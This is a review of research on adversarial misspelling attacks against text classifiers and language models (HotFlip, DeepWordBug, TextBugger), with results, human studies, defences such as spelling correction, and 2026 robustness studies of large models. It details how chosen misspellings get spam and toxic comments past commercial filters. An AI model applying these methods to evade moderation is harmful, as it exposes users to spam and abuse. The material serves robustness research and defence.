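Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, attacked character-level models, which have no unknown-word token for ordinary letters. Their white-box method searches for the single letter change that will increase the model's loss most. Changing letter $a$ to letter $b$ moves the single 1 in the letter's row from position $a$ to position $b$. If $x_{ij}$ is the row for the $j$-th letter of the $i$-th word and $J$ is the loss, the estimated effect is

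$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

If the gradient is −0.2 at "d" and 0.9 at "P", for example, changing that "d" to "P" should raise the loss by about 1.1. HotFlip picks the position and letter with the largest estimated increase. Estimating every change this way takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, while trying each change would take about 14,000 runs for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols.

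The formula gives only a rough estimate, like the similar sum Liang and colleagues used to check "flim". HotFlip deals with this partly by using the estimate only to rank possible changes and computing a new gradient after each change it makes. It also runs a beam search that keeps the ten most promising versions at each step. It treats inserting or deleting a letter as a series of changes, because every later letter in the word moves one place, and scales the estimate down according to the length of the series.

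The target model sorted news items into four topics. It labelled one item World with only 57% confidence, which made the item easy to attack. Changing "a mood of optimism" to "a mooP of optimism" made the model label it Sci/Tech with 95% confidence. Successful attacks typically changed more than one letter. The attack changed 4.18% of characters on average and fooled the model on more than 90% of items, even counting only wrong answers with at least 90% confidence.

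A character-level model builds its representation of each word from the letters, and Ebrahimi and colleagues examined how a single edit changed that representation. When "local" became "loral", the words with the most similar representations were "moral", "coral" and "morals". Removing the first letter of "lowered" moved its representation close to those of "powered" and "owed". A character-level model may therefore treat a misspelled word as a different word, whereas a word-level model doesn't recognize it.

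To preserve meaning, HotFlip allows a letter change only if the resulting word is not in the vocabulary. The researchers asked crowd workers for the topics of 600 news items, half of them altered in ways that made the model misclassify them. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered items. This is good evidence that people still give altered text the same label, at least when the label is a topic.

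Replacing whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to a word-level classifier of film reviews, requiring that the new word have a similar vector and the same part of speech. With one or two replacements they could fool the model on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. (Wallace and colleagues later used the same gradient estimate to find their trigger phrases, without these requirements.)

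Training on altered texts cut HotFlip's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32% and the model's error rate on normal news from 8.27% to 7.65%. Training on random letter changes lowered the success rate only to 95.63%.

### DeepWordBug finds the words without a gradient

Gao and colleagues built DeepWordBug, a black-box attack that ranks the words in a text and misspells the highest-ranked ones. They tried four ways of scoring a word. Three compare the model's confidence in its label on two versions of the text, shown here for "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant".

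| Score | Confidence on | minus confidence on |
|---|---|---|
| Replace-one | This is definitely my favorite restaurant | This is definitely my (unknown) restaurant |
| Head | This is definitely my favorite | This is definitely my |
| Tail | favorite restaurant | restaurant |

In symbols, with $F$ for the confidence, the head and tail scores of word $x_i$ are

$$\text{head}(x_i) = F(x_1,\ldots,x_i) - F(x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

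$$\text{tail}(x_i) = F(x_i,\ldots,x_n) - F(x_{i+1},\ldots,x_n)$$

and the combined score is $\text{head}(x_i) + \lambda\,\text{tail}(x_i)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the tail. The replace-one score is a close relative of the deletion-based importance score. Against a word-level model it has a special property: it is exactly the loss of confidence that misspelling that one word will cause.

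The program then edits the highest-ranked words in one of four ways. It swaps two neighbouring letters ("Comptuer"), substitutes a random letter ("Computnr"), deletes a letter ("Compter") or inserts one ("Comnputer"). A swap counts as 2 towards the edit distance and the others count as 1. The program works down the list until the total reaches a limit, 30 in the main experiments.

Gao and colleagues tested DeepWordBug on eight datasets, including news, product reviews and spam. They attacked a word-level LSTM and a character-level CNN, which processes short runs of characters. The table gives the average fall in accuracy.

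| How the program chose what to edit | Word-level LSTM | Character-level CNN |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.82% | 10.97% |
| Replace-one score | 63.02% | 48.58% |
| Head score | 44.40% | 11.05% |
| Tail score | 68.05% | 31.79% |
| Combined score | 64.38% | 30.35% |

The best figures in the paper's abstract, 68% and 48%, are falls relative to the original accuracy. On news items, for example, the tail score cut the LSTM's accuracy from 90.5% to 21.3%, which counts as a fall of 76%. The two figures also come from different scores, so an attacker who had to choose one score beforehand would do a little worse on at least one of the models.

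The tail score beat the replace-one score on the LSTM once the attack misspelled many words, probably because it leaves out everything before the word being scored. The replace-one score measures the effect of a misspelling directly, but only for one word at a time. If a review contains both "great" and "wonderful", the model may stay confident when either is missing, so both get low scores. With the tail score, earlier praise cannot hide the importance of later praise.

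The kind of edit and the size of the vocabulary, which the researchers varied from 5,000 to 20,000 words, made little difference to attacks on the word-level model. This is because the model replaces every word outside its vocabulary with the same unknown-word token, and very few misspellings are in a vocabulary of any size. Other word-level models trained for the same task also misclassified most of the altered texts, and their accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%.

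The limit of 30 is loose for short texts. Against the word-level model it allows 30 misspelled words, nearly three quarters of a typical news item, which had about 41 words. Choosing the words at random cut accuracy on these items only from 90.5% to 89.3%, so that method may have altered fewer words than the limit allowed. In the spam dataset, where emails averaged 190 words, 30 misspellings came to 16% of the text.

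One of the printed examples is an ordinary work email about gas pipelines, which the model had correctly classified as legitimate. After the attack, the model labelled it spam with a score of 1.00, and part of the email read "the east texma gsa ststem tp hte caethage curve". A patient reader might recover "gas system", but only someone who knows the subject is the Carthage pipeline would recognise "caethage".

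Gao and colleagues found that 70% of the unknown words in the email data were in spam, so the model had learned to treat the unknown-word token as a sign of spam. Misspelling words therefore makes a message look more like spam, and the attack is better at getting legitimate mail blocked than at getting spam through. Spammers had a similar problem in 2003, when Graham's filter rated "V1agra" as more suspicious than "Viagra". DeepWordBug could still get spam through by misspelling the words that most strongly marked it as spam. In one example, it changed "news" to "nwes" and "thousands" to "thuosands", and the spam score fell from 1.00 to 0.14.

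Gao and colleagues anticipated the objection that people can see such changes. They argued that readers still understand the original meaning, so the right label is the same, and cited research showing that jumbled letters slow reading by only about 11%. But that figure is for words with reordered internal letters, according to a page by Cambridge's Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), who ran the study, concluded that some jumbled sentences are fairly easy to read and others are not. DeepWordBug also replaces letters, and it can change the first letter of a word, as when "as" became "bs" in the pipeline email. Gao and colleagues did not test their altered texts on people.

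Misspellings can fool a classifier even if the attacker doesn't rank the words first. Li, Vargas and Sakurai (2019), in *Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification*, searched for a fixed list of misspelling rules to apply to any text. One rule inserts an "a" after the letters "il", which turns "film" into "filam". With at most five edits per text, their best list made a film-review classifier misclassify 38.67% of sentences. The search used the classifier's answers, but the attacker needs no further access once the list exists.

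### TextBugger tries five changes and keeps the best

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, added two things that DeepWordBug lacked: a choice between several changes to each word, and a check on how far the text has drifted from the original. The black-box version works as follows:

1. Submit each sentence separately, discard those to which the model gives a different label from the whole text, and start with the sentence in which its confidence is highest.
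2. Rank the words in that sentence by the importance score, deleting each in turn.
3. Try five changes on the top word and keep the one that lowers the model's confidence most.
4. Give up if the text is no longer similar enough to the original. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go on to the next word.

The white-box version skips the sentences and ranks all the words by gradient.

| Change | "foolish" becomes | Restriction |
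|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish | only words shorter than six letters |
| Delete a letter | folish | never the first or last |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | fooilsh | never the first or last; only words longer than four letters |
| Replace a letter with a lookalike or a neighbour on the keyboard | fo0lish | |
| Replace the whole word | silly | one of the five words with the nearest vectors |

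(The first example is the researchers' own, but it breaks their rule because "foolish" has seven letters.) Leaving the first and last letters in place fits the reading research better than DeepWordBug's edits do. TextBugger used the last option, which isn't a misspelling, less than any other against the commercial toxicity services.

For the similarity check, Li, Ji and colleagues used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector. If $p$ and $q$ are the vectors of the original and altered texts, their similarity is

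$$S(p,q) = \frac{p \cdot q}{\|p\|\,\|q\|}$$

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The attack fails if the similarity drops to 0.8 or below. This stops the program from altering word after word without limit, though it does not measure how strange the text looks.

The table compares TextBugger with DeepWordBug on commercial services. Both attacked film reviews on the first four and online comments on the last two.

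| Service | TextBugger's success rate | Words it changed | DeepWordBug's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 100% | 1.2% | 68.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 100% | 5.7% | 56.3% |
| IBM Watson | 97.1% | 8.6% | 34.5% |
| Google Cloud | 70.1% | 1.9% | 43.6% |
| Google Perspective | 60.1% | 5.6% | 33.5% |
| Aylien Offensive Detector | 68.4% | 32.0% | 53.1% |

DeepWordBug always changed 10% of the words, while on most services TextBugger changed fewer and succeeded more often. Much of the difference is probably because TextBugger chooses the best of five changes for each word, whereas DeepWordBug picks its edit at random. Film reviews averaged 216 words, so Amazon's service changed its answer after two or three words were altered. In one case, the edits "Unf0rtunately", "terrib1e" and "wea k" changed the service's rating of a review from 100% negative to 89% positive. The researchers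 reported their findings to the companies, which promised to fix the problem in their next versions.

Perspective classified 98.7% of the comments correctly before the attack, and it resisted the attack better than most of the sentiment services. In the paper's example, TextBugger lowered a comment's toxicity score from 92% to 22% by misspelling two swear words and changing "hell" to "helled". The comments averaged only 55 words, so about three changes per comment were enough.

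### What 297 readers noticed

Li, Ji and colleagues tested their altered texts on people, which Gao and colleagues did not do. They used 500 original and 500 altered texts, drawn from film reviews and online comments. Half of the altered texts came from white-box attacks and half from black-box attacks, and all had fooled the classifiers they targeted. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each text as positive or negative, or as toxic or not, and marked any words that looked suspicious. Three workers labelled each text, and no worker could label more than 20. The study collected 3,177 valid annotations from 297 workers.

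The workers gave the correct label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts, a gap of about ten answers if the annotations were split evenly. Nearly all the mistakes in both groups were on a few texts whose original wording was ambiguous. This is strong evidence that people label the altered texts the same way as the originals. The texts were opinions and insults, where a changed word can damage the meaning more than in the news items that Ebrahimi and colleagues used.

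The workers marked 30.1% of the planted errors and 38.0% of the errors that were already in the texts, and Li, Ji and colleagues concluded that their changes were inconspicuous. The average planted error was no more noticeable than an ordinary one, but planted errors made up 65.5% of all errors in the sample. An altered text therefore had roughly three to five times as many errors as an unaltered one, depending on which texts the count covers. If a reader has a 30% chance of spotting each planted error, and a review contains five, the chance of spotting at least one is about 83%.

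Spotting an error does not reveal an attack, since people also make mistakes. Workers found inserted spaces most easily, followed by replaced letters. Among the replaced letters, they noticed "0" in place of "o" but seldom noticed "1" in place of "l". Replaced words were the hardest to find, unsurprisingly, since a reader without the original has nothing to compare them with.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a larger annotation project, reported worse results for such attacks in general. It ran 14 attack methods on standard language tests, using TextBugger to make typing errors. Only about 10% of the raw results kept their original label according to at least four of five annotators. That figure covers all the methods, including some that rewrite whole sentences. Typing errors made up 933 of the 2,546 examples with altered words in the final collection, compared with 431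 from the synonym attack TextFooler. This suggests that misspellings passed the checks relatively often, although TextBugger may have produced more examples to start with.

### Half the words and nearly every link

Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2021) re-tested TextBugger in *ReinforceBug* on emails, tweets, restaurant reviews and toxic comments. They write that it changed more than 59% of the words on average, but their tables show 21% to 47%, depending on the dataset. Even these lower figures are several times what Li, Ji and colleagues usually reported.

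The difference probably comes from the similarity check. TextBugger as published rejects any altered text whose similarity to the original is 0.8 or lower, but the altered texts in the re-test averaged only about 0.62. Sabir and colleagues used a limit of 0.60 for their own attack and seem to have loosened TextBugger's in the same way. The re-test therefore does not show that the published attack usually misspells a third of a text, but it does show that how good the altered texts look depends heavily on the limit, because the program keeps misspelling words as long as the limit allows. Even with the strict limit, TextBugger had to change 32% of the words to fool Aylien's detector.

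The more damaging finding is that TextBugger altered 97.67% of the links in the spam tweets and 35.21% of those in the emails. A link with a wrong letter leads nowhere or to someone else's website, so the spammer gains nothing, even though a classifier may pass the tweet and a person may still recognise it as spam. The student and crowd-worker studies could not detect this failure because participants judged only what label each text deserved. Sabir and colleagues' own attack leaves links, names and email addresses unchanged. This and its other restrictions, including limits on spelling and grammar errors, made it succeed less often than TextBugger.

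Their count of spelling errors supports the complaint that TextBugger's texts look wrong. The share of misspelled words in tweets rose from 10.67% to 25.77%. Their grammar count is less convincing. The automatic checker they used gave the toxic comments an error rate of 25.60% before any attack and 19.98% after TextBugger had altered them. The attack is unlikely to have improved the grammar, so something else in the text probably affected the checker's results.

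### Why the misspellings look artificial

Some of the errors are ones nobody makes by accident. A slip of the finger can produce "awfuly" or "hte", but not "mooP" or "st.upid", and people rarely hit the space bar in the middle of a short word such as "weak". Replacing "o" with "0" is a familiar trick, which may be why the workers in the TextBugger study noticed it. HotFlip chooses letters by gradient and DeepWordBug substitutes them at random, so their substitutions don't depend on which keys are close together. "Computnr", for example, is an implausible typing mistake for "Computer" because "n" and "e" are far apart on the keyboard.

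The position of the errors can also reveal an attack. Real typing errors occur in all sorts of words, but these programs target the words that most influence the verdict. TextBugger's most frequent targets in film reviews included "awful", "worst" and "terrible". A review that spells "cinematography" correctly but misspells every insult looks deliberately altered. Online comments are an exception because people there often disguise swear words on purpose, so "shti" in an angry comment would look normal.

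An edit can also turn a word into another real word, as when deleting one letter changes "ships" to "hips", an example from Ebrahimi and colleagues. The reader then has no spelling mistake to correct, and the sentence may become nonsense or mean something else. A word-level model also has a vector for "hips", so the edited word no longer becomes the unknown-word token. HotFlip prevents this when it alters a text by banning edits that produce words in the vocabulary. DeepWordBug has no such ban, and TextBugger's only precaution is to avoid inserting spaces into longer words, which might split into two real ones.

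These edits also depend on people typing the language letter by letter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) still treats DeepWordBug and TextBugger as the standard attacks of this kind, but notes that researchers have hardly explored how well such methods work in Japanese, which mixes several writing systems.

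## Spelling correction, word fragments and typing errors since 2019

Misspelling attacks kept working after 2018, although spelling correction and word fragments should have made them harder. A spelling corrector can turn "terrib1e" back into "terrible" before a classifier reads it. BERT and the language models that followed it split words into fragments, so a misspelling no longer becomes the unknown-word token. Yet in 2019, changing one letter was enough to make BERT misclassify about half of the film reviews it had previously got right. Typing errors still lower language models' scores in 2026, although the newer studies insert errors at random, which is a much milder test than an attack.

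### Random errors and chosen errors

The best-known early study of random errors is Belinkov and Bisk's *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017). According to Sperduti and Moreo's survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), it tested translation systems that read text as characters or as word fragments. Artificial misspellings, such as swapped letters, shuffled letters and letters replaced by those on neighbouring keys, made every system significantly worse. Belinkov and Bisk also inserted real errors, collected from Wikipedia edits and from corrections of language learners' writing, and these did less harm than the artificial ones.

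Ravichander and colleagues (2021) found the same difference when they had people retype questions without being able to correct their mistakes. The resulting errors harmed question-answering models slightly less than artificial ones did. Agarwal and colleagues (2007) suggested that real errors do less harm because people repeat the same abbreviations and mistakes, so a model can learn them from its training text. Agarwal and colleagues also found that artificial errors in up to 40% of words hurt topic classifiers less than expected, probably because most words reveal little about the topic.

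None of these errors targeted the words that a model relied on. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, defined accuracy against someone who does choose the errors:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\min_{s' \in A(s)} \mathbb{1}\big[C(s') = y\big]\Big]$$

Here $A(s)$ is the set of altered versions of the sentence $s$ that the rules allow, $C(s')$ is the classifier's answer for one such version $s'$, and $y$ is the correct label. $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the minimum is 0 if any version fools the classifier. A test with random errors averages over the versions instead of taking the minimum. If a review allows 500 one-letter changes and 5 of them fool the classifier, a random typing error will fool it 1% of the time, but an attacker who can try all 500 will always succeed.

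### Correcting the spelling first

Li, Ji and colleagues tested spelling correction as a defence in their TextBugger paper. They ran the altered texts through a context-aware Microsoft spelling checker, then submitted the corrected texts to the commercial services they had attacked. The table gives attack success rates on film reviews for the first four services and on online comments for the last two.

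| Service | TextBugger, no checker | TextBugger, with checker | DeepWordBug, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 100% | 20.8% | 9.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 100% | 32.2% | 15.9% |
| IBM Watson | 97.1% | 27.1% | 12.2% |
| Google Cloud | 70.1% | 22.2% | 15.9% |
| Google Perspective | 60.1% | 35.6% | 16.5% |
| Aylien Offensive Detector | 68.4% | 42.7% | 30.4% |

The checker stopped at least two thirds of TextBugger's successful attacks on film reviews but only about two fifths of those on comments. It corrected fewer than 40% of the swapped letters in comments sent to Perspective and Aylien, perhaps because spelling checkers tend not to suggest swear words. It also reversed fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, since replacing "foolish" with "silly" creates no spelling mistake. Li, Ji and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could use more of these replacements.

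This test overstates the defence's strength, because TextBugger chose its changes while attacking the services without a checker. An attacker who could query the service with the checker in place would see which misspellings got through and keep those. The test of the other defence, adding altered texts to the training data, has the same problem. Retraining cut TextBugger's success rate against an LSTM toxicity classifier from 94.8% to 11.0%, but the second figure apparently counts how many altered texts fooled the retrained model, without a new search for its weaknesses.

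Correcting everything also has drawbacks. Sperduti and Moreo cite the linguist Barbara Plank's point that there is no single standard to correct towards, since "labor" and "labour" are both right. Some misspellings carry meaning. A reviewer who writes "goooood" is stressing an opinion, and correcting it to "good" removes emphasis that a sentiment classifier could use.

### What a misspelled word looks like to BERT

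A subword model has a vocabulary of word fragments. Byte pair encoding, a common way to build this vocabulary, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the pair that most often occurs together. Common words get their own entries, and the model assembles rarer words from smaller pieces. Because those pieces include single letters, a misspelled English word almost never becomes the unknown-word token.

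For example, take an invented vocabulary that contains "beautiful", "be", "ua", "ti", "ful" and all the single letters, and a program that always takes the longest piece that fits. It reads "beautiful" as one piece. If two letters change places, it reads "beuatiful" as four:

$$\text{be} + \text{ua} + \text{ti} + \text{ful}$$

The model has learned from thousands of sentences that the single piece "beautiful" expresses praise. The four fragments have vectors that reflect their use in other words, such as "before", "actually", "nation" and "awful". Unlike a word-level model, this one still receives every letter, but in a combination that was rare or absent in its training data. It has to infer the writer's meaning from the fragments and the rest of the sentence.

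Measurements on real vocabularies suggest that this is difficult. Benamar and colleagues (2022), whose work Sperduti and Moreo summarise, took 100 misspelled words from each of three kinds of French text and measured how similarly two French versions of BERT represented the wrong and right spellings. The average similarity was 39% for medical texts, 27% for emails and 19% for legal texts, where 100% means that the vectors for the two spellings point the same way.

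### One letter against BERT

Pruthi and colleagues attacked BERT and several older models that classified single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They allowed four kinds of error: swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter, inserting a letter, and replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. To keep the text readable, they did not change the first or last letter of any word, words shorter than four letters, or very common words.

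The attack tries every permitted change until the label flips. If no single change works and the rules allow a second, it keeps the change that lowered the model's confidence most and tries every permitted change to the remaining words. The table gives BERT's accuracy without a defence, after retraining on altered reviews, and with another model that first predicts the intended words.

| Errors the attacker may make | BERT | BERT after retraining | BERT behind a word recogniser |
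|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.3% | 89.6% | 88.3% |
| one swap | 64.1% | 69.2% | 88.3% |
| one deletion | 59.2% | 63.6% | 81.1% |
| one neighbouring key | 54.3% | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| one insertion | 46.2% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| any one of the four | 45.8% | 47.0% | 75.0% |
| any two | 24.6% | 20.2% | 68.0% |

A single inserted letter made BERT less accurate than random guessing, which would score 50% with two labels. Human readers were barely affected. Pruthi and colleagues checked 50 altered reviews that had fooled a model and found that 48 still expressed the original opinion, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones. The sample is small, but the result is plausible for reviews with one or two wrong letters.

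Pruthi and colleagues retrained the model by repeatedly expanding its training data with reviews that fooled the current version, until its accuracy under attack stopped improving. This recovered only 5 of the 26 points that BERT lost to one swap, and the retrained model did worse than the original against any two errors. It had learned to handle the altered words in its training data, but the attacker could misspell others. The gains were much smaller than those in the TextBugger paper, probably because Pruthi and colleagues generated new attacks against the retrained model.

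Reading words as fragments or letters made the models easier to attack. When the attacker could make one error of any type, the accuracy of a word-level LSTM fell from 79.2% to 58.6%, while that of an LSTM that read single letters fell from 70.3% to 32.6%. This is because an attacker can give a model that reads fragments or letters many more distinct inputs. Under the rules of the attack, "beautiful" allows 6 swaps, 7 deletions and about 200 insertions. A word-level model receives the same input for nearly all of these, so if one fails, the others will too. BERT receives a different set of fragments for almost every one, and the attacker needs only one that works. This also explains why insertions did the most damage and swaps the least.

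### Guessing the intended word

The defence in the last column of the table is a separate network that reads the whole sentence and predicts the correct spelling of each word before BERT sees it. Pruthi and colleagues based it on a design by Sakaguchi and colleagues (2017). The network represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of the letters in between, regardless of their order. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore look identical to it, so swapping inner letters cannot change the prediction, which is why accuracy stayed at 88.3% under a swap. "From" and "form" also look identical, and the network has to use the surrounding words to tell them apart.

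Pruthi and colleagues trained the recogniser on film reviews with artificial errors and gave it a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They tried three ways of handling a word outside that list:

- pass the word on to BERT unchanged;
- replace it with the neutral word "a";
- hand it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of 78,470 words, trained on a larger set of reviews.

The second recogniser made the system the best speller. It got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% when it put "a" in place of unfamiliar words and 11.2% for After the Deadline, an open-source spelling checker. Yet BERT did better under attack with the cruder method, scoring 75.0% against 73.0%. To explain this, Pruthi and colleagues measured what they called sensitivity. They generated every altered version $s'_1, \ldots, s'_n$ of a sentence with one misspelled word and counted how many different inputs reached the classifier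 after correction:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\text{number of different inputs from } s'_1,\ldots,s'_n}{n}\right]$$

For BERT, sensitivity averaged 30.3% when unfamiliar words passed through unchanged, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word. For insertions alone, the neutral word reduced it to 0.8%, so 200 ways of inserting a letter would produce only one or two different inputs. A corrector that always makes the same guess leaves an attacker few inputs to choose from, even if the guess is sometimes wrong.

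This protection lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by two points. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 89% to 84% because the recogniser changed correctly spelled names. The recogniser was trained on the same four kinds of error that the attack used, so it is less clear how it would cope with TextBugger's inserted spaces, which turn one word into two. It also cannot detect a replacement that is a correctly spelled word.

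### Typing errors in large language models

Large language models may handle misspellings better than the BERT of 2019 because they were trained on far more misspelled text. Several studies from 2026 measure how well they do, all using random errors.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered six sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, mathematics and logic. Each word had a 50% chance of selection and each character a 50% chance of an error, which is far worse than most people's typing. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) changed a single letter in a chosen share of the words in MMLU, one of those six sets, which has exam questions on many subjects. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) inserted, deleted and replaced letters in 500 requests to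 a voice assistant, which 41 models had to sort into 60 types. The paper does not state how many errors were made.

| Model | Task | Words with errors | Accuracy before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | six question sets | about half | 78.64% | 74.36% | Romanou and colleagues |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | six question sets | about half | 73.97% | 64.65% | Romanou and colleagues |
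| Llama 3.3 70B | six question sets | about half | 66.41% | 58.92% | Romanou and colleagues |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | MMLU | 5% | 91.26% | 86.45% | Suresh and colleagues |
| GPT-4o mini | MMLU | 5% | 82.10% | 74.85% | Suresh and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 5% | 66.7% | 51.01% | Suresh and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | voice requests | not stated | 62.4% | 61.1% | Ganesh and colleagues |
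| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | voice requests | not stated | 71.8% | 60.1% | Ganesh and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | voice requests | not stated | 51.8% | 25.9% | Ganesh and colleagues |

Claude Opus 4.5 lost only about 4 points when half the words contained errors. GPT-5 lost more than twice as much, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning and note that it would probably do better with more. Both models date from 2025, and their makers' newer, stronger models may lose less.

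Part of the drop may come from questions that the errors made unanswerable. Romanou and colleagues used a language model to check the four alterations most likely to damage a question, including typing errors. It flagged only 5 of 2,400 altered questions as having lost information needed for the answer. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the model 94% of the time. Since the model had flagged almost nothing, the experts probably saw damage in most of the remaining 6%, which is enough to matter when the losses are 4 to 9 points.

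The figures for 5% of words are harder to believe. GPT-4o mini lost 7 points when 5% of the words contained an error, but only 6 more when the share rose to 75%. Llama 3.1 8B lost almost 16 points at 5%, whereas in *Brittlebench* it lost about 9 with errors in half the words. The two studies used different prompts and shared only some of their questions. Any other difference between the runs with and without errors would also produce a sudden drop followed by a slow decline, so this measurement is worth repeating before relying on it.

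In the study of voice requests, the 28 models that were reasonably accurate to begin with lost between 1.3 and 25.9 points of accuracy when the requests contained typing errors. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model on clean requests but fell slightly behind Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on requests with errors. Requests averaged only seven words, so one garbled word could remove the main clue to what the user wanted. The exact order of the models means little, because Ganesh and colleagues made only one random set of errors and a one-point difference on 500 requests is only five answers.

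Reasoning gave limited protection. GPT-5-thinking-nano lost nearly 5 points on MMLU even though most of its written reasoning suggested it had detected the errors. In *Brittlebench*, writing out its reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points across typing errors, deleted common words and extra spaces.

Extra spaces hurt Claude more than misspellings did. When Romanou and colleagues inserted up to ten spaces after about a tenth of the characters, accuracy fell by 6.49 points. A space inside a word breaks it into unusual fragments, as TextBugger's "wea k" did. Splitting words in the instructions for programming tasks led models to copy the stray spaces into their programs, producing lines such as "return numbe r", which do not run.

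Typing errors can do more damage in Japanese, because people usually type the sound of a word in Roman letters and software converts it into Japanese characters. Someone who types "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation) gets a meaningless string. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* simulated this in 384 multiple-choice questions, with random errors in 10% of the eligible characters or words. Swapped and mistaken keystrokes consistently lowered the accuracy of the eleven models, which had 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. Choosing the wrong word with the right sound, such as the "sanka" that means oxidation, had little effect. The models may have recovered the meaning from the context, but these errors were also possible only in words from a short list.

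### What the errors change inside a model

Suresh and colleagues looked for the cause of the lost accuracy using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates a language model's internal numbers into a longer list of more interpretable ones. If $x$ holds the model's numbers for one fragment of text at one layer, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz$$

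where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $W$, $b$ and $D$ are adjusted in training so that $\hat{x}$ comes close to $x$ while few entries of $z$ are active. Ideally each entry stands for one concept. For Llama 3.1 8B, $x$ has 4,096 numbers and $z$ has 65,536.

Typing errors activated more concepts, and accuracy fell as the number of active concepts grew. Suresh and colleagues interpret the additional concepts as spurious ones that distract the model. They found the same increase in a small model trained only on children's stories without typing errors. One wrong letter in every word activated nearly 30% more concepts than clean text did. That model read single letters, so unusual word fragments cannot be the whole explanation. The higher count alone does not prove that the extra concepts caused the wrong answers, since some of them may represent that a word is misspelled.

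Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, followed errors through every layer of GPT-2, using 300 passages from Wikipedia. They replaced 5%, 30% or 50% of the letters with neighbours on the keyboard. At 5%, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing an error, and the average probability that GPT-2 gave to each next fragment fell from about 2% to 0.3%. Much of this fall was unavoidable, because the model also had to predict the misspelled words, which cannot be done reliably.

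Chan and colleagues also compared the model's internal values for the clean and altered passages in each layer. Keyboard errors and random letters changed these values more than shuffling the order of the fragments did. But a misspelled word usually breaks into more fragments than the correct one, which pushes everything after it to a later position. The comparison then matches fragments that do not correspond, and they caution that their measure cannot separate this shift from a real change in how the model represents the text.

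They avoided the problem when they compared random and chosen changes by always replacing one fragment with exactly one other. At the same randomly selected positions, they substituted either a random fragment or the one that most increased the model's loss, which they found using the gradient, as HotFlip does. With up to 30% of fragments replaced, GPT-2's average loss rose from 3.92 to 8.52 for random replacements and to 11.03 for chosen ones. The chosen replacements did more damage in all six models, four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, whether the limit was 5% or 30%.

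Pruthi and colleagues searched each film review for the most harmful typing error, but none of the 2026 studies did this with their questions. The 2026 accuracy figures therefore show how careless typing affects large language models. Someone who could try hundreds of misspellings of the same question would probably lower accuracy further.

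## How the 2019 requirements judge the three methods

By 2019, misspelling, deletion and insertion had all changed classifiers' answers, and researchers had shown some of the altered texts to people. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin and colleagues wanted an attack to preserve a text's meaning, its fluency and the label people give it. They dismissed all three methods in one sentence, writing that misspelling words, erasing single words and inserting or removing phrases "result in unnatural sentences".

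Jin and colleagues did not test this claim. Their human judges saw only unaltered texts and the output of their own attack, TextFooler. They compared TextFooler with the misspelling attack TextBugger using automatic measures. Against an LSTM that classified IMDB reviews, TextFooler succeeded 99.7% of the time and changed 5.1% of the words, while TextBugger succeeded 86.7% of the time and changed 6.9%. The TextBugger figures are identical to those its inventors had published, so Jin and colleagues may never have had texts altered by TextBugger to show the judges.

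Their source on deletion was Li and colleagues, who erased words to explain a classifier's answers, not to fool it. Their source on insertion was Liang and colleagues, whose student readers noticed hardly any of the alterations. *Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) still repeats their verdict almost word for word, but for phrase insertion it cites a paper on a different subject, attacking remotely hosted models by training a substitute.

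### Replacing words with near-synonyms

TextFooler begins by deleting words, but only to find out which ones matter. It uses the usual importance score, except when deleting the word $w$ changes the label from $Y$ to another label $\bar Y$. The rise in confidence in the new label then counts too:

$$I_w = \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})\big) + \big(F_{\bar Y}(X_{\setminus w}) - F_{\bar Y}(X)\big)$$

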